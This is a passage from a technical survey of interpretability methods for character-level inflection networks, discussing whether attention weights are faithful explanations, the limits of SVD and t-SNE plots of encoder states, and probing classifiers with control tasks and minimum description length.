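The last row comes from the fourth test, in which they trained a whole network to imitate the original's predictions with different attention. For each text, training minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

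where $\hat{y}_a$ and $\hat{y}_b$ are the predictions of the adversarial and original networks, $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_b$ are their attention weights, TVD and KL measure differences between probability distributions, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pushes the weights apart. This produced networks with clearly different weights and nearly the original F1 on all four tasks. However, the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found text by text.

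The ordinary LSTM's weights therefore pick out words that are useful for the task. But this doesn't show that the LSTM itself relied on those words, because the test measures how well another network can use the weights. For the same reason, a low score for the adversarial weights doesn't show that the adversarial LSTM ignored the words they favour. On film reviews, that LSTM scored 0.905, while the simple network using its weights scored only 0.700. Perhaps the LSTM's encoder had moved the information about *brilliant* to the state at *and*. A large weight on *and* would then correctly reflect what the LSTM used, but it wouldn't help a network that sees only the word *and*.

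In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) kept a trained LSTM's parameters and pushed only its attention weights away from the originals. Its accuracy on film reviews fell from 90 to 76 per cent. When they instead trained a new network, an adversary, with the same aim, accuracy was again 90 per cent. This is some evidence for their inference that the new encoder distributes information differently across its states. The trained adversary therefore shows that attention maps can't be compared across networks as if their states had the same contents, but it doesn't show that either network's map is false.

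The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that adversarial training failed to produce different weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### Sparse weights

Meister and colleagues tested whether attention identifies the words that mattered to a prediction when only a few weights are above zero. They compared softmax with sparsemax on three classification tasks. The table gives Kendall's τ between the LSTM's attention weights and gradient scores, first for the encoder states and then for the input words.

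| Task | States, softmax | States, sparsemax | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Review sentences | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Sparse attention is an almost perfect guide to which states matter. Much of this agreement is automatic, because a state with zero weight adds nothing to the average and so has no influence through it. Agreement between the weights and the importance of words stayed low, rising clearly in only one of the three tasks. A word whose state has zero weight can still have influence, because other states can contain information about it.

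Meister and colleagues conclude that sparsity may even make attention harder to use as an explanation, but these results are too mixed to support that. They also write that sparser attention spreads importance over more input words, yet they report negative correlations between sparsity and spread, which would mean the opposite. A safer conclusion is that sparsity fixes the problem of many small weights but does not change context mixing.

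### Tests on translation

Unlike these classifiers, an inflection network computes new attention weights for every output character, chooses from a few dozen characters instead of two labels, and can often predict the next character from those it has already produced. Translation is similar, apart from its much larger output vocabulary, so it is the closest task with good evidence.

In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) tested a recurrent network that translates German into English. The network scores encoder states with a learned matrix, as Wu and colleagues' soft-attention network does. They changed the attention at one output step at a time, kept the earlier steps unchanged, and checked whether the network still produced the same word. The table separates function words, such as *the* and *of*, from content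 words.

| Change to the attention weights | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle them | 33% | 6% |
| Make them all equal | 53% | 11% |
| Remove the largest | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of the above leaves the word unchanged | 68% | 21% |
| Keep only the state with the largest weight | 71% | 83% |
| Set them all to zero | 9% | 0% |

Function words make up 68 per cent of the output, so about 53 per cent of all output words stayed the same under at least one of the first three changes. In one example, the network wrote *accessible* with most of its attention weight on *verfügbar*, the German word for it, and still wrote *accessible* when *verfügbar* had no weight and *alle* ("all") had the most. The end-of-sentence marker was unchanged in 94 per cent of cases, so an attention map gives almost no information about why the network stopped.

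Moradi and colleagues take this as evidence that attention can't reliably explain a translation, but their results for content words are more favourable to attention. Nearly four-fifths of content words changed under every alternative they tried, although a wider search would probably find more alternatives that leave them unchanged. When the network could read only the state with the largest weight, it kept 83 per cent of content words. The top position therefore usually supplied enough information, which matters if people read the map by looking for the darkest cell in each row.

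The decoder keeps function words more often because it can predict many of them from the English it has already generated. It still needs some input from the German, since with all attention set to zero it kept only commas.

In *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021) later turned the first three changes into a score, the share of output words that change in all three tests. For Czech to English, the score was 78 per cent for content words and 33 per cent for function words. They then continued training with a penalty when the original word stayed highly probable under altered weights. This raised the scores to 89 and 82 per cent without making the translations worse. Training that only sharpened the attention did not help, giving 73 and 33 per cent.

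The extra training made the decoder depend on attention for words that it could previously predict from context. Someone who wants trustworthy attention maps might accept this change, but the retrained network doesn't show how the original network chose its function words.

Inflection probably has a similar division. To copy the stem, a network must find each next letter in the input, so its attention should matter as it does for content words in translation. To write a regular ending, the decoder may need little more than the tags and the letters it has just written, so its attention could change without affecting the output. This is a guess based on translation, and the share of predictable characters will differ by language.

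### The missing test on character-level hard attention

No one seems to have published a test of this kind on character-level hard attention. Neither Aharoni and Goldberg nor Wu and Cotterell tested whether a trained network would produce different output if it attended elsewhere in the input.

The closest evidence comes from a crude aligner that Makarov and colleagues tried. It often put the pointer on the wrong letter, but it reduced accuracy only slightly when there was plenty of training data. The network trained with it was in effect an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's. It also had a different encoder from the network trained with the better aligner, and each network may really use the states its pointer selects.

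For the 2018 model that sums over positions, part of the removal test needs no experiment. Suppose a researcher removes position $k$ and scales up the other weights, as Serrano and Smith did. The new probability of character $y_i$ follows from the model's formula:

$$p_{-k}(y_i) = p(y_i)\,\frac{1 - r_{ik}}{1 - \alpha_{ik}}$$

Here $\alpha_{ik}$ is the attention weight and $r_{ik}$ is the position's responsibility, its share of the character's probability. Removing a position therefore makes the character less likely only if the responsibility is larger than the weight. In the earlier example, *e* had a probability of 0.46. The *o* of *flog* had a weight of 0.6 but a responsibility of only 0.15, so removing it would raise the probability of *e* to 0.98. The *g* had a weight of 0.4 and a responsibility of 0.85, so removing it instead would lower the probability from 0.46 to 0.12.

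This calculation settles only the question about states. To find out which letters the information came from, a researcher would have to change the letters and rerun the encoder.

### Attention in speech recognition

Speech-to-text models are closer to character-level transducers than the classifiers are, because their input and output mostly run in the same order. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) examines the attention between decoder and encoder in three transformer-based models. One has 125 million parameters and transcribes English. The other two have 474 million and 878 million parameters, and both transcribe English and Italian and translate between them.

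They compared attention with saliency maps, which score how much each part of the input affects each output token. To make a map, they split the spectrogram, a picture of the sound's energy by time and frequency, into small regions, blanked out about half of them at random, and measured how much the probabilities for each token changed. They repeated the blanking and measuring 20,000 times for every explanation. They also made a second set of maps by blanking out encoder states instead of sound, again 20,000 times. Attention acts on encoder states, so comparing it with the second set removes the effect of context mixing in the encoder.

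Computing the maps for the smallest network took about 27 hours on one graphics processor, while transcribing the same test recordings, which produces the attention weights anyway, took about two and a half minutes. Attention weights would therefore be a very useful substitute if they matched the maps.

In the English-only network, the attention weights of single heads had correlations with input saliency between −0.02 and 0.52, and averaging the heads of the last layer raised the correlation to 0.59. The best choice of heads depends on the purpose, since the best single head in Whisper did better than the average at timing words. With attention averaged over heads and layers, correlations with input saliency ranged from 0.49 to 0.63 across the multilingual networks and tasks. Correlations with encoder-state saliency were higher, from 0.52 to 0.75 over all three networks. In the English-only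 network, the correlation was 0.75 for encoder states and 0.58 for the input. Context mixing therefore accounts for some of the mismatch between attention and saliency, but much of it remains when saliency is measured on the encoder states.

These results are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. The usual way to turn a correlation into a share is to square it, which gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear relationship with the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a quarter, so Papi and colleagues misread the statistic when they describe attention as capturing about half of the input's relevance. The range from 0.49 to 0.63 corresponds to roughly 24 to 40 per cent, and the range for encoder states to between about a quarter and a little over half. These are shares of the variation in a saliency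 map, not of the reasons for an output.

They also ran a deletion test on the English-only network. They blanked out the parts of the input that an explanation ranked highest, in steps of 5 per cent, and measured how quickly the transcription got worse. A higher score means that the network relied more on the highest-ranked parts.

| Explanation | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| Attention | 41.2 |
| Saliency, reduced to time only | 52.9 |
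| Saliency, by time and frequency | 91.3 |

The fair comparison is between 41.2 and 52.9, because attention cannot distinguish high from low frequencies. This difference in detail accounts for most of the gap between 41.2 and 91.3. The saliency method also has an advantage in this test, because both the method and the test work by blanking out sound. Attention was still the weaker explanation at equal resolution, by a clear margin.

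### A stable map that failed

People often trust an attention map because it looks much the same for similar inputs. Won (2026), in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, checked stability and faithfulness separately in a network that distinguishes real voices from synthetic ones and from recordings played back to a microphone. The network uses measurements of the voice and the recording channel to set how much it attends to each of 13 layers of WavLM, a pretrained speech encoder, so the weights apply to layers, not to moments in time.

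The average map was extremely stable. Across 200 random resamplings of the recordings, the rank correlation between maps was 0.99, and the same cell always had the largest weight. Won then removed one layer at a time from the attention and measured how much the error rate rose. For played-back recordings, removing layers with more weight tended to raise the error rate more, with a rank correlation of 0.62 (p = 0.03). For synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28 (p = 0.35). With only 13 layers, this result is too uncertain to show that layers with more weight matter less, but it gives no evidence that they matter more.

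A possible reason is that the classifier also receives a plain average of the 13 layers, which bypasses the attention. When Won removed everything that came through the attention, the error rate for played-back recordings rose from 2.00 to 2.76 per cent, but for synthetic speech it fell from 2.19 to 1.52. For synthetic speech, then, the map described a part of the network that slightly increased errors. An inflection decoder has a similar bypass, because its own state reaches the output without an attention weight. Won trained only one network, so the exact correlations could change with another training run, but the map's stability did not guarantee that it was faithful.

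### How reliable are the yardsticks?

All these studies judge attention against another measure of importance, and none of those measures is known to be correct. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this for gradients and leave-one-out scores, and Papi and colleagues call their saliency maps a "silver reference" because no gold reference exists.

The measures can disagree strongly. In Meister and colleagues' transformer with ordinary softmax attention, τ between the attention weights and the importance of words in film reviews was 0.67 when importance was measured by gradients, but only 0.20 when it was measured by leave-one-out. On the hockey and baseball posts, the values were 0.54 and 0.05. Relevance propagation (LRP) is another measure, which works backwards through the layers to divide an output's score among the inputs. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) is about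 cases where its scores differ from leave-one-out scores.

How well attention compares with other methods can also depend on whether a test scores the whole ranking or only the top item. *LAYA* (2025) applies attention to the layers of image classifiers. Gradient methods were better at ranking all the layers by the effect of removing them, but the layer with the largest attention weight was on average the most influential one. Attention could therefore be the better choice for finding the most important layer, even if it ranks the full set less accurately.

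Each measure of importance also misses some effects. Jain and Wallace compute gradients with the attention weights held fixed, so the gradients leave out any influence that a word has by changing those weights. Leave-one-out scores miss duplicated evidence. If a review contains *awful* twice and one occurrence is enough for the prediction, deleting either changes nothing, so both appear unimportant. Blanking out half the input at random, as in the speech study, partly avoids this problem because it sometimes removes both.

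Deleting the *o* from *flog* leaves *flg*, which resembles nothing in the training data and also moves the *g* to a new position. The output may then change because the string is unfamiliar, even if the network didn't need the *o* to predict that character. Replacing the *o* with *a* keeps the positions but gives the network a different stem to inflect. A careful test would try several replacements for each letter and combine the results from many words, since a four-letter word has only six pairs of letters to rank.

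## Plotting encoder states in two dimensions

An attention weight explains little unless we know what the encoder state contains. Aharoni and Goldberg also looked for patterns in the states themselves by reducing each one from 200 numbers to two and plotting it as a point.

### From 200 numbers to two

Their method was singular value decomposition (SVD). Stack the states into a matrix $X$ with one row per character, here 500 rows and 200 columns. SVD splits this matrix into three:

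$$X = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are directions at right angles to each other. The first is the direction along which the states are most spread out, the second has the most of the remaining spread, and so on. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ contains the singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure the spread along each direction. Multiplying $X$ by the first two columns of $V$ gives each character two coordinates, and the plot's share of the total spread is

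$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

People often subtract the average state from every row first, which turns the method into principal component analysis (PCA) and makes this figure a share of the variance.

The plot drops the other 198 directions, so two states that differ only along those appear at the same point. Groups that overlap in the plot may therefore be separate in the full space. Projection never moves points further apart, so a gap between two groups in the plot is a real gap between the states. SVD doesn't use letter or position labels. If the points for one letter form a group, that structure was already in the states.

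### Letters and positions in German verbs

Aharoni and Goldberg picked 500 characters at random from input words in the development part of CELEX, their German verb data, and computed the state for each character in its word. They plotted the states of the soft-attention network and of the pointer network, colouring each plot once by letter and once by the letter's position, from blue near the beginning of the word to red near the end.

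| Network | Coloured by letter | Coloured by position |
|---|---|---|
| Soft attention | same letters group together | almost perfect gradient along the horizontal axis |
| Pointer | same letters group together, in much more isolated groups | gradient visible but less clean |

On their poster, Aharoni and Goldberg summed this up by calling soft attention more sensitive to location and hard attention more sensitive to characters. The plots are good evidence that both encoders record both properties, but weaker evidence that they differ in this way. The soft network's plot has position on its horizontal axis, so only the vertical axis is left to separate a few dozen letters. Its letters might be as far apart as the pointer network's along a third or fourth direction that the plot leaves out.

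They suggested that the contrast comes from how each decoder keeps track of its place in the word. A soft-attention decoder has to find the right place by scoring the encoder states. If the states at the two *e*s of *legte* were identical, they would always get equal weights, and the decoder could not attend to one without the other. Position information in the states would help the decoder distinguish them, and would also avoid what the paper calls collisions when the states are averaged. The pointer network's decoder can track its place from its own step actions, so its encoder states need position information less.

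This explanation is plausible, but they introduced it with "may be explained by" and did not test it. Wu and colleagues' 2018 hard-attention network would be a useful comparison, because it has no steps but predicts from one state at a time instead of an average. The need to find the right place would be the more likely cause if its states showed position as clearly as the soft network's, and averaging would be more likely if they looked more like the pointer network's.

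### How much position comes free

A recurrent encoder may record position without any training. The simplified encoder described earlier keeps a fraction $v$ of its running vector at each letter. If the average input from a letter is $m$, then the average running vector at position $j$ is

$$m\,(1 + v + v^2 + \dots + v^{j-1})$$

With $v = 0.9$, this gives $m$, $1.9m$, $2.71m$ and $3.44m$ at the first four positions, so the average state moves steadily in one direction as the word goes on. This requires only a nonzero average input, which random embeddings will nearly always give because some letters are much more common than others.

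An untrained encoder is therefore the natural baseline for the position plot. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) could read a simple input feature from the last hidden layer of a different kind of network with at least 98 per cent accuracy before any training. Aharoni and Goldberg did not plot an untrained encoder, so we can't tell how much of either gradient came from learning to inflect. An untrained baseline couldn't explain why soft attention had the cleaner gradient, however, because both networks have the same kind of encoder.

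That difference might still be an accident of training. Networks that start from different random parameters end up with different states, and one plot for each kind of network doesn't show how much the gradient varies. The researchers had already trained five networks of each kind for their accuracy results, so repeating the plots would have taken little extra work.

### Separating position from letter

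German endings such as *-en* make some letters more common near the end of a word. Many of the CELEX inputs are past forms like *legte*, so *t* and *e* often come late. An encoder that recorded only letters would therefore put many late characters in the same regions, and the position colouring would show a gradient, though only a rough one because *e* is also the second letter of *legte*. This could partly explain the pointer network's weaker gradient, but it is hard to explain the soft network's almost perfect one this way. Plotting only the *e*s would settle much of the question, because differences between letters couldn't explain any order among them.

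Aitken, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend*, found a more general way to separate the two. They wrote each encoder state as a sum:

$$h_t = \mu_t + \chi_x + \Delta h_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average of all states at position $t$, $\chi_x$ is the average for input symbol $x$ of what remains after subtracting $\mu_t$, and $\Delta h_t$ is the rest, including information about neighbouring symbols. The decoder states are split in the same way. With dot-product attention, every score is a sum of nine products, and the sizes of these products show what the attention depends on. This decomposition is more informative than a plot because it measures what the attention calculation uses as well as what the states contain.

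Recurrent networks with soft attention were first trained to replace letters with numbers, for example B, A, C, A, D with 2, 1, 3, 1, 4. The product of the two position parts accounted for nearly all of the attention score. When the task was to sort letters alphabetically, an output's position no longer matched that of the relevant input, and this product was negligible. On a set of artificial commands in which some words change order, it made up more than 77 per cent of the score. In English-to-French translation, no single product dominated.

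Inflection is closer to replacing letters than to sorting them, so these results support the idea that soft attention uses positions recorded in the states to locate its place in the input. They don't show that soft attention causes the encoder to record those positions, because Aitken and colleagues also trained recurrent networks without attention, and the states of those networks were grouped by position too, with neighbouring positions closest together. The study didn't include a pointer network, and its encoders read in only one direction.

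Their method can also measure how much the states vary with position when the symbol is held fixed. In the recurrent network with attention, subtracting the position part removed 90 per cent of the variance among states for the same input word in the command task, but only 8 per cent in translation. A similar figure for each of the 2017 networks would be much more informative than the colour of a plot. German endings would need some care, though, because the method computes the position averages first. If most words ended in *n*, part of what the encoder records about *n* would count as position.

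### Features that are too small to see

SVD ranks directions by spread, which need not match their importance to the decoder. Suppose two features of the letters each have a variance of 100 and position has a variance of 1, all along separate directions. The two plotted axes hold 99.5 per cent of the variance, but the plot does not show position. The decoder then multiplies each state by learned matrices. If one of them scales the position direction by ten and leaves the others unchanged, position has the same variance as each letter feature in the next calculation.

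In a controlled experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network to output two features of strings of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of a single digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network got both right on new strings, using the same last hidden layer. *Representation biases*, a later paper by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature explained over half of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5 per cent. A plot of the first two principal components had two clusters, one for each value of the easy digit, and almost no trace of the hard feature, so someone with only the plot would conclude that the network had learned only the easy one.

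The pointer network's fainter position gradient therefore doesn't show that its decoder makes less use of position. The difference could also come from the order in which each network learned its features. When Lampinen and colleagues taught their network the hard feature first, the gap between the hard and easy features narrowed, although the easy feature still dominated. The soft-attention network had to learn its alignments, while the pointer network was given them, so the two may have learned position at different stages.

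Aharoni and Goldberg do not report how much of the variance the two axes in their 2017 plots capture, so it is unclear how much the plots leave out. If the axes captured 90 per cent, the plots would show most of the differences between states, though possibly not the ones the decoder needs. If they captured 10 per cent, even large features could be missing.

### Ordered curves from random steps

A large share of variance and a tidy order are still no guarantee of meaningful structure. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, applied PCA to points that each differ from the one before by a random step. They proved that, for a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, axis $k$ holds a share of $6/(\pi^2 k^2)$ of the variance. That is 61 per cent for the first axis and 15 per cent for the second.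 After $t$ of $n$ steps, the coordinate on axis $k$ is proportional to

$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

When a high-dimensional random walk is plotted in two dimensions, its path runs from one end of the first axis to the other without turning back. If the points were coloured from blue to red in order of time, they would form a smooth arch with a horizontal colour gradient.

Neuroscientists have met the same problem. Signals that change smoothly, or that are shifted copies of each other, yield principal components that look like waves even when nothing in the signals oscillates. Shinn (2023) calls these phantom oscillations, and Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss Shinn's paper in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*.

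States within a word also change gradually, because each keeps part of the one before. A plot of the states from one long word would therefore probably look ordered whatever the encoder had learned. This is less of a problem for the 2017 plots, because their 500 characters came from many words. If each word took its own random path, the paths would go in different directions and their positions would not line up, but they would if all the words drifted the same way, as in the calculation with the average input $m$. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that, with a constant drift, the first component of a long walk gives the direction of the drift. The untrained encoder is therefore the right control here as well.

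Some smooth curves reflect a real regularity in the data rather than an artefact. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why the names of the months form a circle in language models. How often two months appear together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and they prove that word vectors learned from such statistics follow sine and cosine curves. In vectors of moderate size, the circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the season.

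### t-SNE and separate training runs

Many researchers now use t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) instead of SVD. It has no fixed directions to project onto. It turns distances between the original points into probabilities of being neighbours, then moves points around on the page until their neighbour probabilities are as similar as possible. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, give the formulas. For original points $x_i$ and $x_j$, the probability is

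$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_j - x_i\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp\left(-\lVert x_k - x_i\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ is set separately for each point, so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The method averages $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$ and divides by the number of points to get $p_{ij}$. For points $y_i$ and $y_j$ on the page, it uses a function that falls off more slowly:

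$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \ne l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

It then minimises $\sum p_{ij} \log (p_{ij}/q_{ij})$.

The first formula is a softmax of negative squared distances, and adding a constant to every score leaves a softmax unchanged. If points in the same group are 1 apart and points in different groups are 3 apart, the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 1,000 to both makes the distances 31.64 and 31.76, so the groups are barely separated, yet t-SNE can produce exactly the same plot. Bergam and colleagues use this to prove that nobody can infer from the plot how well separated the original clusters were. They also broke up a two-cluster plot by adding a single point at the average of the data. Earlier proofs show that round, well-separated clusters remain visible, so t-SNE is reasonably good at displaying strong clusters but poor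 at measuring them. With SVD, a gap in the plot is a lower limit on the real distance.

In *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models*, Astrach and Pinter (2025) trained a character-level transformer several times, from different random starts, to inflect Turkish words written in phonetic symbols. They then used t-SNE to plot the embeddings of all the sounds from all the runs together. Embeddings of the same sound did not cluster, which they took as a sign that the runs provided usefully varied data for the classifiers they trained next.

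The missing clusters have a simple explanation. Take three invented embeddings and rotate them by 90 degrees:

| Sound | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| b | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| p | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| a | (0, 3) | (−3, 0) |

In both runs, *b* is 1 unit from *p* and about 3.6 from *a*. But the two *b*s are 2.8 apart, so the nearest neighbour of each is the *p* from its own run. The rotation doesn't change what a network can do, because the next layer multiplies the embeddings by a learned matrix, which can undo the rotation. Training therefore doesn't favour any one orientation, and the result depends on the random starting weights.

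Other networks behave similarly. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) reports that training the same image network repeatedly gave nearly the same distances between points but different coordinates. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that PCA fitted to one run did not align the others, but PCA fitted to each run separately gave similar plots. *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) found that a rotation or reflection aligned the representations of separately trained image networks well.

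The Turkish plot is therefore no evidence that the transformer failed to group similar sounds. It is also weak evidence of variety between runs, because rotating a representation changes its coordinates but not the relations between sounds. Plotting each run separately, or aligning the runs by rotation first, would show whether those relations are stable. Repeating the 2017 plots for several networks would also require fitting SVD to each network separately.

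### When the simplified picture stops fitting

People usually plot a network's vectors to understand how it works in general, including on inputs outside the plot. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplified vectors support such general conclusions. They put the simplified vectors back into the network and checked whether it still behaved like the original.

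In one study, researchers trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The network had to predict which type of bracket closes next. When the researchers plotted its attention vectors along two singular directions, the vectors were arranged by nesting depth. This suggested that the network used a sensible method, finding the most recent bracket at the current depth. The researchers then simplified the network by keeping only the strongest singular directions of the queries and keys. With as few as four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. With eight directions, the simplified network failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often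 succeeded.

Another simplification put all the attention on the position with the largest weight. The simplified network matched the original well except on nesting deeper than in training, where it was slightly more accurate, so someone who relied on it would have overestimated the original's accuracy.

They repeated the SVD test on transformers that predict the next character of computer code, trained only on Java. Simplifying one attention head at a time changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java, though deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. The effect was largest when the network had to copy a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head reduced agreement with the original network to 75 per cent on Java and as low as 61 per cent on the other languages. This result is the most relevant to inflection, which also consists largely of copying letters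 from the input.

Friedman and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The singular directions came from familiar examples, so they may miss directions that matter only for new ones. Or the features needed for new examples may be present in the familiar ones but have too little variance to be included, as with the hard feature in the binary-digit experiment.

A similar test of the 2017 plots would replace each encoder state with its two-dimensional version and let the decoder inflect the word. The decoder would probably fail even on familiar verbs, because it has a few dozen letters to distinguish. The number of directions it needed to succeed would show how much the plot leaves out.

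Lampinen and colleagues (2025) cite these results as examples of a wider pattern in which a network's vectors are misleading about what it computes. In their own comparisons, a network trained on both easy and hard features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy features, and very different from one trained only on the hard ones. This also weakens Aharoni and Goldberg's 2017 conclusion that their two networks functioned very similarly, which they based partly on the similarity of the plots.

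Lampinen and colleagues still think that analysing vectors is worthwhile. They adopt a practical standard from neuroscience, which requires that people can read the information from a pattern and that changing the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way. The coloured plots address only the first requirement, and only informally.

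## Training classifiers to find features in the representations

Aharoni and Goldberg's plots showed two of the 200 directions in each encoder state. A probe can use all 200 and gives a numerical score.

### How a probe works

Researchers first train the network and freeze its parameters. They run many words through it, save the vector at each letter, and label each vector with the property they want to find, such as whether the letter stands for a voiced sound. They train the probe on most of these labelled vectors and test it on the rest. The simplest probe is linear:

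$$p(\text{label}) = \mathrm{softmax}(A h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the vector, and $A$ and $b$ are the probe's own parameters. A non-linear probe, usually called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, adds at least one hidden layer:

$$p(\text{label}) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h)\right)$$

An MLP probe has a hidden layer with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. This layer lets the probe find patterns that a linear probe misses. Suppose the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to voiced sounds, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to voiceless ones. No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe classifies at most three of the four vectors correctly, while an MLP probe can classify all four.

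A probe can reach high accuracy in two ways even if the network has not learned the property. First, if the vectors identify each letter, the probe can learn from its own training labels which letters are voiced. Second, even an untrained network passes on information about its input. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) trained probes on recurrent networks with random parameters. According to Hewitt and Liang's summary in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), the untrained networks did almost as well as trained ones at part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on), and fell clearly behind only when the probe had few training examples.

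### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed comparing each probe with one trained on a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so *dog* might always be labelled a verb. The network can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

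They tested this on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model built from LSTMs, with 45 possible tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, hidden layer of 1,000 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, hidden layer of 10 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger MLP scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on real tags and 21.6 points higher on random ones, so its extra capacity mostly helps it memorise. Dropout, the most popular way of limiting the capacity of such probes, did not reliably make them more selective, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

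Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on ELMo's first layer, 96.6 on its second, and 96.3 on an untrained LSTM that read ELMo's word embeddings. The second layer barely beat the untrained LSTM on accuracy, but it had the highest selectivity, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained LSTM. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe has to rely more on what the network learned about parts of speech.

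Control tasks are less helpful for single letters. A language has a few dozen letters, so almost any probe can memorise a random label for each. The probe can also memorise the real labels, such as whether a sound is voiced, because each sound always has the same one. A better test is to train the probe on some sounds and test it on others. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) makes the same distinction for words, where a control probe can do well by memorising if the training and test sets share words, but not if they share none.

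Some researchers shuffle the labels item by item instead, so the same word can have different labels in different places and the classifier has no consistent word-label pairs to memorise. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this shuffling to check that the labels and vectors are related, and adds a control that predicts the labels from the surface text alone.

Even the original kind of control can mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting a language model scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Judged by this gap, known as selectivity, it would rank as the worst probe tested, although it compared favourably in the paper's other tests. The paper questions the assumption that a good score on random labels must come from the probe itself.

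### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured both how hard it is to train a probe to predict the labels and how accurate it becomes. In their setup, a sender has the vectors and their labels, and a receiver has only the vectors. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels.

Without a probe, sending each label takes $\log_2 K$ bits, where $K$ is the number of classes. For 1,000 items and three classes, this uniform code takes about 1,585 bits. If the sender and receiver share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending the label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. That is 0.15 bits at a probability of 0.9, 1 bit at 0.5 and 3.3 bits at 0.1, so a confident mistake takes more bits than sending the label without a probe.

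The receiver also needs the probe. In the online code, both sides build it as they go. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels with the uniform code, both sides train the same probe on them, and the sender uses it to encode the next portion. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. For $n$ items, with the portions ending at $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_S = n$, the total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j=t_{s-1}+1}^{t_s} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{s-1}(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

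where $x_j$ is the vector of item $j$, $y_j$ is its label, and $q_{s-1}$ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first $t_{s-1}$ items. The inner sum is the cost of one portion. The compression score compares this with the uniform code:

$$C = \frac{n \log_2 K}{L}$$

A probe that needs 500 bits for the 1,000 labels therefore scores 1,585/500, or about 3.2. Here are invented costs for two probes that are equally good by the end:

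| Labels | Bits, pattern found early | Bits, pattern found late |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 158.5 | 158.5 |
| Next 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Next 200 | 120 | 240 |
| Last 600 | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 498.5 | 668.5 |
| Compression | 3.2 | 2.4 |

The two could have equal accuracy after training, but the first has a higher compression score because the classifier needs fewer examples to learn the pattern from its vectors.

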